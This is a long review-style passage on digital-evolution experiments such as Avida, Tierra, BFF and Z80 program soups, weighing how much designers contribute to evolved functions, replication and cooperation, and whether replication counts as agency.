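The 360 populations covered every way of withdrawing one or two of the eight simpler rewards, and EQU evolved at least once under each of them. So no particular simpler reward was necessary, but the populations did need some of them. Populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they produced more different genomes on average (21.5 million) than populations rewarded for everything (12.2 million).

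Lenski and colleagues traced one population's ancestry to see how simpler functions helped EQU evolve. The first program in it to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. The program also used 22 of those 35 for simpler functions. Just before EQU appeared, a mutation destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and halved its fitness. The next mutation produced EQU but destroyed AND. Gaining EQU multiplied fitness by 32 and losing AND divided it by 4, so fitness rose eightfold. When the researchers reversed the harmful NAND mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU.

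"The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features" anticipates the objection that its experiments "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions. It replies that evolutionary theory requires this, since the theory holds that complex features arise by modifying simpler ones that were already useful.

### How critics measure the designer's contribution

Winston Ewert, William Dembski and Robert Marks argue in detail that Avida succeeds because of information its designers put in, chiefly through rewards for simpler functions, which they call "stair steps". In their joint paper, which Dembski (2009) presented in *Deconstructing Avida*, they also report that a simple evolutionary search, using only the prior knowledge available to Avida, reached EQU in far fewer instructions than Avida did.

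Dembski, Marks and Ewert all wrote in support of intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than natural selection does. *The Search for a Search* (2010), by Dembski and Marks, lists Dembski's affiliation as the Discovery Institute, the main organisation promoting that view. Ewert was affiliated with the institute's research arm, according to *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014), a post on The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary theory. Dembski announced an earlier paper with Marks under the title *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature* (2009). They aimed to show that simulations like Avida don't support Darwinian evolution. That is a good reason to check their inferences, but their measure can be useful to people who reject that aim.

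Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, call the measure *active information*. If a blind search succeeds with probability $p$ and an assisted search with probability $q$, the active information is

$$I_+ = \log_2 \frac{q}{p}.$$

They illustrate it with a lock that has five wheels numbered 0 to 9. With eight tries at 100,000 combinations, the chance of opening it is 8 in 100,000. Someone who knows that every digit is even has only 3,125 combinations to consider, so the chance rises to 8 in 3,125. The hint makes success 32 times as likely and is therefore worth 5 bits. A false hint would have a negative value.

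Applying the formula to Avida runs into a difficulty, because EQU evolved in none of the 50 populations that were rewarded for nothing else. Taking $p$ to be zero would make the stepping stones worth infinitely many bits, but 50 failures are also compatible with a small chance of success. If each population evolves EQU with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, then $n$ runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that we can't reject at the usual 5% level is the one that makes this probability exactly 0.05:

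$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 50$ the bound is about 5.8%. With all nine rewards, EQU evolved in 46% of populations, so the stepping stones were worth at least

$$\log_2 \frac{0.46}{0.058} \approx 3 \text{ bits}.$$

The 46% is an estimate from 50 runs. If the true rate were about 33%, near the bottom of its 95% confidence interval, the figure would fall to 2.5 bits. The figure has no upper limit, because the true $p$ could be arbitrarily small. Showing that the stepping stones contributed at least 10 bits would take about 6,700 failed runs.

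This calculation uses evolution without stepping stones as its baseline, rather than blind search. Dembski and Marks allow other baselines, and this one is more informative here because nobody knows how many of the $5.6 \times 10^{70}$ possible genomes of the ancestor's length perform EQU. With this baseline, the 3 bits exclude whatever the designers contributed through the reward for EQU itself, the choice of instructions and the ancestor. By the same method, withdrawing one or two stepping stones made a difference of only about 0.4 bits, which could be due to chance (P = 0.08).

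### Does nature supply the same information?

Dembski and Marks build on the No Free Lunch theorems, according to which no search method beats any other on average across all possible problems. A search that does better than chance must therefore suit the problem in some way. They conclude that a programmer supplied the necessary information. Dembski had earlier used the theorems to argue against natural selection in living things.

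Häggström (2005) replied to that argument in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*. He examined the assumptions behind Dembski's model and concluded that it had no relevance to evolutionary biology. Averaging over all possible problems amounts to giving every genome a fitness at random, so changing one letter of an organism's DNA would be as disruptive as replacing all of it. In reality, most organisms survive a small change to their DNA, though none would survive a complete scramble.

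In *Fitness surfaces and searches*, Felsenstein and English (2015) answered a later paper in which Dembski, Ewert and Marks defined a search more broadly. They imagine an organism with 1,000 DNA bases. Each base could change to any of three others, which gives 3,000 neighbouring genomes. In every generation the organism moves to its fittest neighbour if that neighbour is fitter than it is. No designer had to choose which genomes were fit, but after one move from a random start, the organism is about 3,001 times as likely to have found the best possible genome as a single random guess. By Dembski, Ewert and Marks's measure, that is over 11 bits of active information.

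This is a fair reply to a definition that considers only where a search ends up. It is less convincing as evidence of what selection adds, because the organism has to compare 3,001 genomes to make its move, and 3,001 random guesses would have about the same chance of finding the best one. Selection does better than random guessing when similar genomes have similar fitness. In the most favourable case, where every series of improvements leads to the best genome, 49 moves will reach it from about $10^{107}$ starting points, and the organism examines only about 147,000 genomes on the way. Felsenstein and English attribute this similarity in fitness to ordinary physics, in which distant things interact weakly, so most changes have limited effects.

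*Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (The Panda's Thumb, 2015) quotes an intelligent-design reply conceding that physics would make fitness smoother than chance would, and that this would supply some active information. The reply's author doubted that this would be enough to account for biology, but admitted having no proof. If physics can supply the information, then finding active information in a system doesn't show that anyone designed it. Felsenstein and English add that anyone who suspects the laws of physics were designed should raise that with cosmologists.

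The argument about nature means we can't infer a designer from active information. In Avida, though, we know the structure came from people, because they wrote the rewards.

### What the rewards specified

We can't tell from the number of bits whether an experiment is contaminated, because active information combines very different kinds of help. Dembski and Marks distinguish knowing something about a lock's combination from knowing how the lock works, such as being able to hear its tumblers, but the measure counts both in the same units. It also counts persistence. By their formula, making 1,024 random guesses at a hard problem instead of one adds about 10 bits, although nobody has learned anything about the answer.

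The designer's information contaminates a result if it contains a concept of the behaviour that we want to explain. Whether it does so in Avida depends on the claim. The experiment can't support the claim that selection discovered the concept of equality by itself, because Lenski and colleagues defined EQU, checked for it and rewarded it. They found that 20 of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU would have been harmful without the reward, so selection would have tended to remove EQU soon after it appeared.

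"The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features" argues that mutation and selection can assemble a complex function from simpler ones, and Ewert, Dembski and Marks have a much weaker case against that claim. Avida checks a program's output without looking at the code that produced it, so the rewards specified what to compute but not how. The 23 populations that evolved EQU did so in many different ways. EQU needed as few as 17 instructions in one program and as many as 43 in another, and it first appeared after 51 to 721 mutational steps. One lineage lost NAND, and half its fitness with it, just before it gained EQU, a step that nobody had specified.

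The stepping stones were not especially contrived either, since Lenski and colleagues rewarded every logic function of one or two inputs except the trivial one that repeats its input. But they did choose the size of the rewards, and doubled the reward for each extra nand a function required. Even the smallest reward doubled a program's speed. Nelson and Sanford, in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, found that no new logic functions evolved in Avida when mutations changed fitness by about 7.5% or less. So the result depends on the size of the rewards as well as their number, and is weaker evidence about adaptations that depend on small advantages.

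Ewert, Dembski and Marks also noticed that the ancestor's 35 filler instructions were all copies of nop-C, which does nothing alone but modifies other instructions. When they replaced it with either of two similar fillers, Avida did worse by their measure. This makes sense, because three of the 19 instructions in the hand-written EQU program in the supplement by Lenski and colleagues are nop-C. The filler has nothing to do with equality in itself, so it is hardly a human concept of the result, but it made the result easier to reach. Only a comparison between different ancestors could show this effect.

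They rightly recommend disclosing how difficult a simulation's problem is and what prior knowledge went into it. For claims about agency, the disclosure would need to describe that knowledge as well as count its bits. Fleeing could still have evolved independently if three bits of prior knowledge came from a general law of motion, but not if they came from a bonus for moving away from predators.

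### Copying without constructing

Even without any logic rewards, the designer would still supply the instruction set. Three of Avida's 26 instructions are for reproduction. One reserves memory for an offspring, one copies a single instruction, and one splits the offspring off. The parent copies its list of instructions, but Avida provides the processor, with its registers and stacks, that runs the new genome.

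Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) point out in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* that this is typical of worlds made of programs. They call the machinery that turns a description into a working individual the *constructor*. They observe that in such worlds the interpreter, the software that executes the programs, does most of the constructing, while the programs do the copying. They make this observation in a review of earlier work and don't prove it, but it is easy to check against Avida.

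Avida's self-copying programs contrast with the self-replicating machine that von Neumann designed for a cellular automaton. His machine carries a tape that describes it. It first reads the tape as instructions and builds a new machine cell by cell. Then it copies the tape, without interpreting it, and gives the copy to the new machine. The part that does the building is itself a pattern on the grid, so the machine reproduces that part too. Estimates of the machine's size run from 50,000 to 200,000 cells, whereas the ancestral program in Avida copies itself with 15 instructions. Cells and instructions aren't strictly comparable, but much of the difference must come from work that Avida does for its programs.

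Cellular automata aren't necessarily better in this respect, because the grid's rule can also do the copying. Cotler and colleagues mention an earlier one-dimensional replicator whose designer had built the copying of structures into the rule. They also describe Christopher Langton's replicating loop of 86 cells, which is far smaller than von Neumann's machine but still copies itself using a description it carries. A replicator's small size therefore doesn't prove that the rule does the copying. To tell whether it does, one has to look at what the rule does when no replicator is present.

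The main theorem of Cotler and colleagues shows that a designer can choose rules that allow general-purpose computation but not reproduction. Their example is a line of cells along which computing units, called heads, move and write. Every head leaves arrows on the cells it visits, and a head stops permanently if it comes close to another head or reaches a cell another has marked. A single head can carry out any computation on its own stretch of the line, but heads can never exchange information or recruit one another, so no head can cause another working head to exist. A program that prints its own text doesn't reproduce either, because it produces a description but nothing that could run it.

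So a substrate can support any computation a computer can perform and still make evolution by natural selection impossible. Researchers who want to observe evolution have to choose a substrate that permits replicators. That choice undermines a result much less than supplying the replicator's parts does, because a rule that only permits reproduction leaves open what reproduces and how. Avida's instruction for splitting off an offspring determines a good part of both.

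Living cells also get help from their substrate, and no replicator does all of its own construction. A cell makes a protein as a chain, which usually folds into its working shape through ordinary chemistry, without instructions for folding. But the forces that fold proteins also act on soap and seawater, whereas Avida's reproductive instructions have no purpose except reproduction. How much a substrate supplies is a matter of degree, and a more general rule supplies less of the particular thing that evolves.

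### Built-in bodies, sensors and energy

Evolution can't produce the parts of agency that the interpreter already provides. An Avida program has a boundary from the start. It occupies one square of a grid, its genome is a separate loop, and it dies when a neighbour's offspring takes over the square. The hand-written ancestor therefore has individuality, one of the standard conditions for agency, before any selection takes place. A program's processor can't wear out, so the program never repairs it, and even a program with sophisticated logic provides no evidence about the evolution of self-maintenance.

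The same is true of sensors. In the predator experiments by O'Donnell and colleagues, looking ahead and attacking were single instructions, so one mutation could supply a complete sensor. A rough way to judge such cases is to count the parts evolution had to put together. EQU required at least 35 instructions in the population that Lenski and colleagues traced, 27 of which were not in the ancestor, while looking ahead and attacking required one each.

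The gauge is imperfect because some instructions are more specific than others. An instruction that attacks prey can serve far fewer behaviours than one that adds two numbers, which could serve almost any. The way a world supplies energy can also be specific, as a recent experiment on cooperation illustrates.

*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) starts with 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes each. The instruction set contains no command to reproduce. Two programs meet in a shared stretch of memory, and one reproduces if its code overwrites the other's half with a copy of itself. In this respect the designers supply less than Avida's do. They still give each program its own processor, and they cut the shared memory in half after every meeting, which keeps every individual exactly 32 bytes long whatever evolves.

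Every program also receives 24 units of energy per round and spends one on each instruction. The programs' relative speeds depend on their energy. An instruction called STEAL takes energy from the partner, but the program that runs it gains only 80% of what the partner loses. Self-replicating programs emerged from the random bytes and made little use of STEAL, even when they met partners at random and had no memory of them. Jha and colleagues describe this as the evolution of cooperation. Their explanation is that theft destroys energy, which slows the programs down and makes it harder for them to copy themselves reliably.

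Jha and colleagues built much of this dilemma into the world before evolution began. They made stealing a single instruction, decided that it should waste energy, and excluded theft without loss because it would have removed the dilemma. They point out that a person can write a replicator for this world in 11 bytes, so 24 units are enough for a program to copy itself without stealing. The programs they class as cooperative still reproduce by overwriting their partners, which most people would not call cooperation in an animal. The researchers acknowledge this and say that by cooperation they mean avoiding theft that destroys energy.

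The researchers varied several of these choices. Stealing remained rare when they changed how much a theft took, and when they let programs set the amount. In a test without mutation, thieves did significantly worse when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16, which supports the explanation based on energy. These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one particular setting, and they are good evidence about which of two options selection favours under scarcity. But the researchers supplied both options, so the experiment doesn't show that a population would evolve either theft or restraint in a world without an instruction for stealing.

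## Do copying and selection arise when nobody programs them?

The Avida populations that evolved logic functions all descended from a self-copying program that a person wrote. Tierra, an older world of self-copying programs, began the same way. Its creator, the biologist Thomas Ray, wanted to imitate the burst of new life forms in the Cambrian period rather than the origin of life. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991), he said he would skip life's early history by engineering an ancestor. He wrote one with 80 instructions and placed it in a block of memory that could hold 60,000.

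The ancestor finds its own beginning and end, requests a free block of memory, copies itself into it, splits the copy off and starts again. Of its 80 instructions, 48 do nothing when they run (Ray, 1995), but groups of four act as labels that help the program locate its own parts. In ordinary machine code, nearly every mutation breaks a program. To let his programs evolve, Ray limited the language to 32 different instructions and let programs find a piece of code by matching its label instead of giving its address. He based this matching on the way proteins recognise each other's shapes. The operating system stops other programs from writing in a program's block, and Ray compared this protection to a cell membrane.

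Ray supplied Tierra's copying, language and boundary but no fitness function, and selection arose without anyone programming it. Programs competed for processor time and memory, and those that copied themselves well became common. Soon there were parasites, short programs that had lost the copying routine and used a neighbour's, and then hosts that resisted them. Nobody had written the parasites or the resistant hosts. However, the operating system did choose which programs to delete when memory filled up, and it removed error-prone programs sooner. Ray argued that selection can arise like this only if programs do their own copying, because a simulator that copies them also has to decide which ones to copy.

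An even older experiment came closer to unprogrammed copying. In 1953 the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli ran a world of 512 cells on an early computer in Princeton. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes his work and repeats parts of it. Each cell is empty or holds a number. At each step a 3 copies itself three cells to the right and a −3 copies itself three cells to the left. If the copy lands where another number has just been, that number's value determines where a further copy goes. Groups of numbers formed on their own and reproduced as units. Some were parasites, and some repaired themselves after damage. But Barricelli programmed the copying of individual numbers, so only the copying of whole groups arose without being programmed.

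To study how copying arises, researchers have to start with programs that weren't written to copy themselves. Cotler and colleagues report that John Koza found self-replicators by random search among Lisp programs and then evolved them further. The best-studied recent system of this kind is BFF.

### A soup of random bytes

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a "soup" with tapes, which are strings of 64 random bytes. A byte is a number from 0 to 255. BFF, a variant of a deliberately tiny programming language, treats ten of these values as instructions. Four move two heads left or right along the tape, two raise or lower the byte under a head by one, two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and two mark the start and end of a loop. The remaining values do nothing, so most bytes on a random tape have no effect.

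At each step the simulation picks two tapes at random and joins them end to end into one 128-byte tape. It runs this tape as a single program, starting from the left, until the program ends or reaches a time limit. The heads can read and write anywhere on the tape, including the code that is running, so code in one half can alter both itself and the other half. The simulation then cuts the tape in the middle and returns the halves to the soup.

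Nothing in this procedure creates offspring or scores a program, and the number of tapes never changes. But suppose the left-hand tape contains a loop that copies a byte from the first head to the second and moves both heads forward one position. If the first head starts at position 0 and the second at position 64, then after 64 passes through the loop the partner has become a copy of the left-hand tape. Each copy can then overwrite other partners in the same way.

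When this happens on a large scale, the soup becomes easy to compress. Random bytes hardly compress at all, while a soup full of copies can be stored as one program and a note of how often it occurs. A soup of nothing but zeros would compress well too, although it contains no program. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues therefore use a measure called high-order entropy, which is roughly

$$\text{high-order entropy} = \text{entropy of the single bytes} - \text{compressed size per byte},$$

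with both terms in bits. Random bytes score about 8 − 8 = 0 and all zeros score 0 − 0 = 0. A soup of copies scores high because it contains many different bytes in a repeated order.

About 40% of runs showed such a takeover within 16,000 rounds. Takeovers also happened with background mutation switched off, when only the programs themselves changed any bytes. Replicators are possible in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, but the researchers never saw one arise. The choice of language therefore explains much of the result, and BFF's language includes an instruction for copying a byte.

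### How much does the soup add to luck?

A replicator must exist before it can spread, so a takeover is a late sign of replication. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for the first replicator. Two of the five researchers, Luca Versari and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, also worked on the original paper, so they are partly correcting their own earlier claim.

To test whether a program replicates, the researchers place it beside 64 bytes of random noise and run the pair. They then place the contents of the second half beside fresh noise and run that pair, continuing for five generations. They do this in nine separate lines and count how many of the 64 bytes are preserved consistently. A program that scores at least 48 counts as a replicator. They chose 48 somewhat arbitrarily, but any threshold above about 20 gives similar results.

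In BFF, the first replicator appeared after 2.5 million interactions on average, over 100 seeds. Each interaction can change two programs, so this amounts to 5 million programs tested. The next experiment replaced the soup with random sampling, in which programs never interact.

| How the programs arose | Mean number tested before the first replicator | Gain over uniform sampling, in bits |
|---|---|---|
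| Uniform random bytes | 29 million | 0 |
| Interactions in the BFF soup | 5 million | 2.5 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes | 1.7 million | 4.1 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 | 6.0 |
| The same, with the value 64 also favoured | 94,000 | 8.3 |

The last column uses the active-information formula, $\log_2(q/p)$. If it takes 29 million draws on average to find a replicator, each draw has a chance of about $p = 1/29{,}000{,}000$. When half the bytes are instructions, the chance rises to $q = 1/450{,}000$, which is 64 times as high, or 6 bits. *From Entropy to Information* (2015) reports the same kind of ratio for Avida's language, measuring how much more often replicators turn up when a person draws instructions in biased proportions.

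The value 64 matters because each program is 64 bytes long. A byte at position 10 of the first program must be copied to position 74 of the joined tape to occupy the same place in the second program. In BFF the tape also stores where the heads start. If they start 64 positions apart, a simple copying loop puts every byte in the right place. If they start 63 apart, every byte lands one place too early, and the program needs extra instructions to align the heads first. Making 64 as common as any instruction was worth another 2.3 bits.

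Knierim and colleagues describe this last method as roughly 25 times more efficient than running BFF. Their other comparisons use the number of programs tested, and by that measure it is about 53 times more efficient (5 million divided by 94,000). They probably mixed units by dividing 2.5 million interactions by 94,000 programs, which gives about 27.

The 6 bits and the 8 bits both come from people, but they reflect different kinds of knowledge. Making half the bytes instructions uses only the knowledge that programs need instructions, which would help in finding almost any working program. Favouring 64 uses knowledge of what a successful copy looks like, so by the standard applied to Avida's rewards, the extra 2.3 bits are contamination in a way that the first 6 mostly aren't. Such a bias can also arise without a person. *Information-theoretic considerations concerning the origin of life*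 (2014) argues that an environment could make a chance replicator much more likely if it happened to produce the building blocks in roughly the right ratios.

We can't tell how much of the bias behind the 4.1 bits in the middle row existed before the first replicator. Knierim and colleagues recorded those proportions shortly before a replicator took over, when it or its relatives may already have been copying their own bytes.

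The soup does rather poorly in the table, but random sampling has an advantage there because every draw is a completely new program, whereas an interaction in BFF changes only one or two bytes in a hundred. Knierim and colleagues therefore also ran a search in which every byte mutates with a small fixed probability. When new bytes were drawn uniformly, this search tested 440 million programs per replicator at a mutation rate of one byte in a hundred, and 200 million at one in fifty. BFF is 40 to 88 times faster. When the proportions were tuned to favour instructions and the value 64, the mutating search needed only 990,000 programs at the lower rate, making it five times faster than BFF.

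The paper concludes that BFF is no better than a simple random process at finding replicators, but this holds when a person has tuned the random process. Compared with untuned mutation at a similar rate, interaction gives an advantage of 5 or 6 bits without requiring anyone to know anything about replicators.

### From one replicator to a takeover

Knierim and colleagues distinguish the appearance of a replicator from its takeover of the soup. Random sampling can find a replicator without any interaction between programs, but the replicator can take over only if programs interact, because it spreads by overwriting others.

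The researchers tested the separation by restricting copying inside the soup. They call it a merger when a program copies several bytes that have not been copied together before. Mergers build on earlier mergers, forming a family tree whose depth can be limited. If a merger exceeded the limit, the researchers cancelled the interaction and restored both tapes. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under strict limits, but they couldn't take over. Even when the researchers forbade copying altogether, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, 40% of runs produced a replicator within 50 million rounds.

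This is a problem for the idea that replicators are assembled from simpler cooperating parts. In *Origins*, a chapter of *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas argues that mergers between simpler entities drive evolution's largest steps and explain how life could begin. He points to the bacteria that became mitochondria. That example is well established, but BFF no longer supports the wider claim about life's origins. Knierim and colleagues still believe that biology makes powerful use of recombination, but they don't think BFF is a good model of it.

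Endogenous selection starts with takeover, when tapes that overwrite their partners with copies of themselves become common and other tapes disappear, though no formula ranks them. But a single takeover shows only that replicators beat programs that can't replicate. Showing that selection continues requires a case where one replicator displaces another because of how it copies.

### Replicators that also solve problems

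*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) provides that evidence. The experiment used random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, a 1970s microprocessor. The soup held 524,288 programs in 32 separate grids, or niches. As in BFF, the simulation joins two programs, runs them and splits the result.

Two kinds of replicator became common, one after the other. The first is a chain of instruction pairs, each of which copies two bytes into the partner program. It has no loop, so it needs all 32 bytes to copy itself. The second uses LDIR, a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, and needs only a few bytes to set where LDIR starts and where it writes. In tests with one, four or eight mutations, LDIR replicators still worked significantly more often than the chains did.

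LDIR replicators also took over in runs without any task or reward, though more slowly. This is good evidence of selection that nobody programmed, since nothing in the world favored robust copying except that broken copies don't spread. But the instruction set was designed for human programmers. Engineers gave the Z80 the LDIR instruction because programmers often need to copy blocks of memory, and it happened to be almost a complete replicator. When the researchers removed it and its closest relatives, programs needed a loop around an instruction that copies one byte at a time to do the same job. Such loops slowly took over in runs with tasks, but in runs without tasks they still hadn't fully replaced the chains after ten million rounds.

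The main experiment does include a task. Each niche has its own polynomial, such as a quadratic, and a program must compute its value for three random inputs between 0 and 15. A program that fails gets an interaction with probability 0.3 per round. One that succeeds gets an interaction with probability

$$p = 1 - C\,\frac{k}{512},$$

where $k$ is the average number of instructions it ran during the test and $C$, normally 0.3, sets the penalty for running longer. Success therefore makes a program between 2.3 and 3.3 times as likely to be chosen. The reward buys only a chance to meet another program. If the program can't copy itself, its solution goes nowhere.

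Replication and problem-solving evolved together over a million rounds. The number of solved tasks fell at first, because the chain replicators had no spare bytes for arithmetic and overwrote programs that could do it. It rose again once LDIR replicators had spread. The tasks also sped up the shift from chain to LDIR replicators, because the latter are compact enough to leave room for a solution.

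The experimenters contributed as much to the problem-solving as they did in Avida. They chose the polynomials, checked the answers and rewarded correct ones. Easier tasks again served as stepping stones to harder ones. When the entire population of 524,288 worked on one task at a time, it solved at most 15 of the 32. Niches that exchanged nothing solved only first-order polynomials. They solved the harder ones when 5% of interactions could involve a partner from any niche, so that solutions to easy tasks could spread to the grids with hard ones. Cicala and colleagues call the resulting sequence an emergent curriculum. The order did emerge, but people had already graded the tasks from easy to hard by including linear, quadratic and cubic polynomials.

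In a control, the simulation itself wrote an exact copy of one program over the other, as a conventional evolutionary algorithm would. The control solved more of the harder tasks than populations that had to evolve their own copying. But populations with self-evolved copying reached the same task from a wider variety of earlier ones, and raising the mutation rate in the control didn't reproduce that variety. Programming the copying is therefore probably better if the goal is to solve polynomial tasks. Letting it evolve is useful only for studying what evolution does when its own mechanisms can change.

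A few programs evolved behaviour that looks more like agency. During the arithmetic test, a storage location called register D holds the input, which is nonzero in 15 cases out of 16. When two programs meet, D always starts at zero. These programs stopped early if D was nonzero and kept copying if it was zero, so they did less work during the test, where work was penalised, than during meetings, where it wasn't. This remained a minority strategy, but it became more common as the researchers raised the penalty.

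### Cooperation on an energy budget

The Z80 soup in which programs could steal energy raises the same issue for a social behavior. Jha and colleagues say that "nothing in our substrate is designed by hand", which is a fair description of the programs, but the instruction for stealing was designed by hand.

They attributed the rarity of theft to the energy it wastes. If the waste alone did the work, thieves should become more common when theft wastes less. To check this, Jha and colleagues varied both the efficiency of theft and the amount taken, with ten seeds for every combination, and made stealing a one-byte instruction that would be easier to evolve. At an efficiency of 25%, thieves made up 21% of the population on average. At 95%, where almost nothing is lost, they made up 20%. The amount taken had no simple effect either:

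| Energy taken per theft | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of thieves | 11% | 17% | 31% | 8% | 23% | 30% |

Thieves stayed in the minority throughout, so the main result holds. But these figures don't show the steady decline one would expect if greedier thieves simply starved. Jha and colleagues conclude that something else must be helping, and suggest it is the programs' ability to evolve how they replicate.

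They illustrate this with a much simpler model, in which agents always cooperate or always cheat and those with more energy are more likely to replicate. If selection happens after the agents interact, cheaters benefit from the energy they have just gained and take over. If it happens before, cooperators win with the same payoffs. So timing can matter. It is less certain that timing explains the soup, because the researchers wrote the timing rules into the model, while the soup's programs copy and steal in the middle of running each other's code.

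In another experiment, programs had to earn energy by doing arithmetic. Each received a number $x$ and could add it either to a constant stored at its location (the solo task) or to its partner's number (the joint task). Rewards were multiples of the normal ration of 24 units of energy. The rewards below assume that when the two programs choose different tasks, the joint answer comes first.

| | Partner does joint task | Partner does solo task |
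|---|---|---|
| Joint task | 6 rations | 2 rations |
| Solo task | 7 rations | 5 rations |

A program gets a larger reward from the solo task whatever its partner does, but two programs that both choose it get less than if they had both done the joint task. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard puzzle about cooperation in game theory. The programs came to favour the joint task, more often when they interacted only with neighbours. Only programs that had nearly run out of energy could get it free. When the researchers made free energy easier to get, fewer programs solved either task.

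In these runs the researchers supplied the dilemma, the two possible answers and the reward for each. The programs had to evolve ways to copy themselves and do the sums, and selection between the two answers followed from how energy affected copying. The result therefore shows which of two rewarded behaviours spreads in a population of replicators. It doesn't show programs discovering that other programs could be partners.

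### Does evolution presuppose an agent?

Hamidi and Deacon would say that all of these experiments take the most important thing, minimal agency, for granted. They take minimal agency to be persistence through replication, and they argue that evolution presupposes units that already persist and replicate. They therefore conclude that evolution doesn't explain agency, and that the search for the source of an agent's goals can't end with it.

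They consider two other places where the explanation might end. One is the kind of order that physics produces by itself, such as a candle flame, which keeps its shape for a while but only by burning up the fuel it depends on. The other is a molecule like RNA that formed by luck and could serve as a template for copies. They regard such luck as close to a miracle, and add that even if it happened, the template would carry no information unless something could read it.

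Their own proposal, *autogenesis*, combines two chemical processes that would each run down without the other. In one, molecules speed up one another's production. In the other, molecules assemble themselves into a container. If the first process makes the material for the second, containers will tend to form where production is fastest and enclose the molecules responsible for it. If a container breaks, production resumes and supplies the material for a new one. Because the unit maintains itself and can fail to do so, it has a standard of success that nobody gave it. Templates come later, to store what the unit already does.

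In BFF, a template can plausibly arise by chance, because one uniform random tape in 29 million is a replicator and a computer can find one in an afternoon. But the odds depend heavily on the substrate. *Information-theoretic considerations concerning the origin of life* gives the example of an enzyme from HIV, a chain of 99 units of which about 75 have to be right. With 20 kinds of unit, random assembly would need more than $10^{97}$ attempts. The enzyme isn't a replicator, and nobody expects life to have started with anything so elaborate, but the comparison shows that we can infer little about chemistry from BFF's odds.

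Hamidi and Deacon's point about reading is much stronger. A BFF replicator is only 64 numbers until an interpreter runs them, and people supplied that interpreter, as they did in Avida. Ashford and colleagues point out this fixed interpreter when they compare BFF with Barricelli's world, though Barricelli had to supply a rule too. On this point the soups fit Hamidi and Deacon's account well, because in every soup the interpreter that reads the template exists before the template does.

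The soups fit less well with the claim that evolution needs units that maintain themselves. Bytes persist unless something changes them. A BFF tape does nothing to hold itself together and can't repair a mutation, and the simulation restores its boundary after every meeting by cutting at byte 64. Selection still began, and in the Z80 soup it replaced one way of copying with a better one. So in a world where things last without upkeep, evolution needs replication, heritable differences and an interpreter, but not self-maintenance. Hamidi and Deacon could reply that no such world exists outside a computer, because the second law of thermodynamics wears everything down. That seems right, but then the need for self-maintenance comes from physics and not from evolution as such.

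Their conclusion also assumes that agency and the starting point of evolution are the same thing. Evolution can't explain the first replicator, and Knierim and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because random sampling found replicators without any selection. But evolution could still explain sensing, memory or self-repair if these appeared later, in the descendants of something that had none of them.

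In *Origins*, Agüera y Arcas avoids the regress by denying that evolution had a starting point. He holds that whatever endures is already subject to evolution, so evolution is "more like a physical law than a biological principle". The 5 or 6 bits that interaction adds before the first BFF replicator appears might be a trace of this early evolution, or they might only reflect that running programs tend to write useful bytes. But if anything that endures is evolving, then so is a rock, and we would still need to explain why some things began to produce more of themselves.

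### Is replication agency-like?

We can describe a replicator mechanically, as a program that "copies the first 64 bytes onto the next 64". This description is as short as saying that the program does everything for the sake of its copies, and it predicts more. A replicator can still look purposeful, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure would probably rate it as goal-directed if we named "more copies" as the goal, because it achieves that far more reliably than a random program. But a seed crystal also causes more crystal to form around it, and few people would call it an agent.

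A program passes Knierim and colleagues' test only if it can copy itself when paired with any random noise. The better it does, the less its success depends on its surroundings. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's standard, its information about the environment has no value, since it would be just as likely to be copied with a different partner. It also wouldn't change its behaviour if copying began to harm it. The population did change when Cicala and colleagues removed the block-copying instruction, so Kenton and colleagues' test might identify something like an agent in the lineage together with selection, but not in any one program.

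Replication alone therefore isn't an agency-like property, although it allows such properties to accumulate. In these soups, the best candidate for having one is the program that checks register D before copying itself. If someone scrambled D so that it was sometimes nonzero when two programs met, the program would sometimes stop instead of copying itself and would leave fewer descendants, so the information in D is useful to it. But the experimenters themselves put a different value in D during their test and penalized longer runs enough for the difference to matter.

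## Does selection for survival produce sensing, memory and learning?

Programs in a soup of random bytes have almost nothing to sense and nowhere to go. Sensing helps an individual survive only if its surroundings vary from place to place or over time, so researchers who study it build worlds with food, walls or rivals. Some of these worlds start with only physical rules, and a body has to form before it can react to anything. In others, every individual starts with a body, senses and a list of possible actions, and evolution only shapes how it uses them.

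### Lenia patterns that survive collisions

In Lenia, a body can form without anyone supplying it, because the growth function changes each cell according to the average value around it. Suppose a cell's value is an amount of matter that grows when this average is between 0.1 and 0.2 (invented numbers) and shrinks otherwise. A cell in empty space has an average near 0, but it has no matter to lose, so it stays empty. A cell deep inside a dense blob has too high an average and shrinks. Only cells near the edge grow. A lopsided blob can move by growing on one side while it dissolves on the other.

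Hamon and colleagues used ten of these rules at once and added up their effects:

$$A^{t+dt} = \Big[A^t + dt \sum_{i=1}^{10} h_i \, G_i(K_i * A^t)\Big]_0^1.$$

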